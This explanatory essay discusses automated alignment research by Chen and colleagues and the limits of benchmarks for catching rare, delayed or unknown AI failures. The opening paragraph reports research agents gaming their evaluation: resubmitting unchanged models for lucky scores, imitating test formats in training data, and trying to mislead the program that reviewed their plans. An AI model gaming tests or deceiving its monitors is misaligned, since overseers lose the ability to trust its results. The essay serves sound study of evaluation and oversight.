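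Some agents gamed even this set-up. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 in which the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Others imitated a test's format in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

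The ten failures were measurable because other people had already noticed each behaviour, most people agreed that it was bad, and researchers had written situations that bring it out, along with a way to score the response. It also helped that a short exchange usually reveals these behaviours. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper's more cautious wording, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is better because people chose the benchmarks and language models grade some of the answers.

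Chen and colleagues accept that an unknown failure gives their agents nothing to improve on. Sometimes a failure becomes measurable after it has happened. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. This is reasonable for failures that do limited damage the first time, but it doesn't help with failures that people can't undo.

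Tests can miss rare failures even when people know what to look for. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a fault, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault rate is below about one in 1,000. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in those tests, but would occur about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations.

Search is less effective when failures take a long time to appear. Five agents can try 150 methods in two days if each attempt takes about an hour. If a failure appeared only after the trained model had worked for two days, the same 150 attempts would take at least 60 days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would match the second reading, though it has not yet been measured.

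One proposal is to train a model on the failures of earlier AI generations so that it can forecast those of the next. This could reveal some unknown failures before release. But the training examples would include only failures that people eventually noticed, so the model would learn little about the kind that people keep missing.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways that automated research on aligning the next system could go wrong. It might find no solution, in which case everyone would know that the problem was still open, or it might produce a convincing solution with an error that neither people nor AI systems detect. Chen's team reduced the second risk by choosing failures that already had tests. A model could still pass all of those tests and have a fault that none of them covers, and it would get the same scores as a model without that fault.
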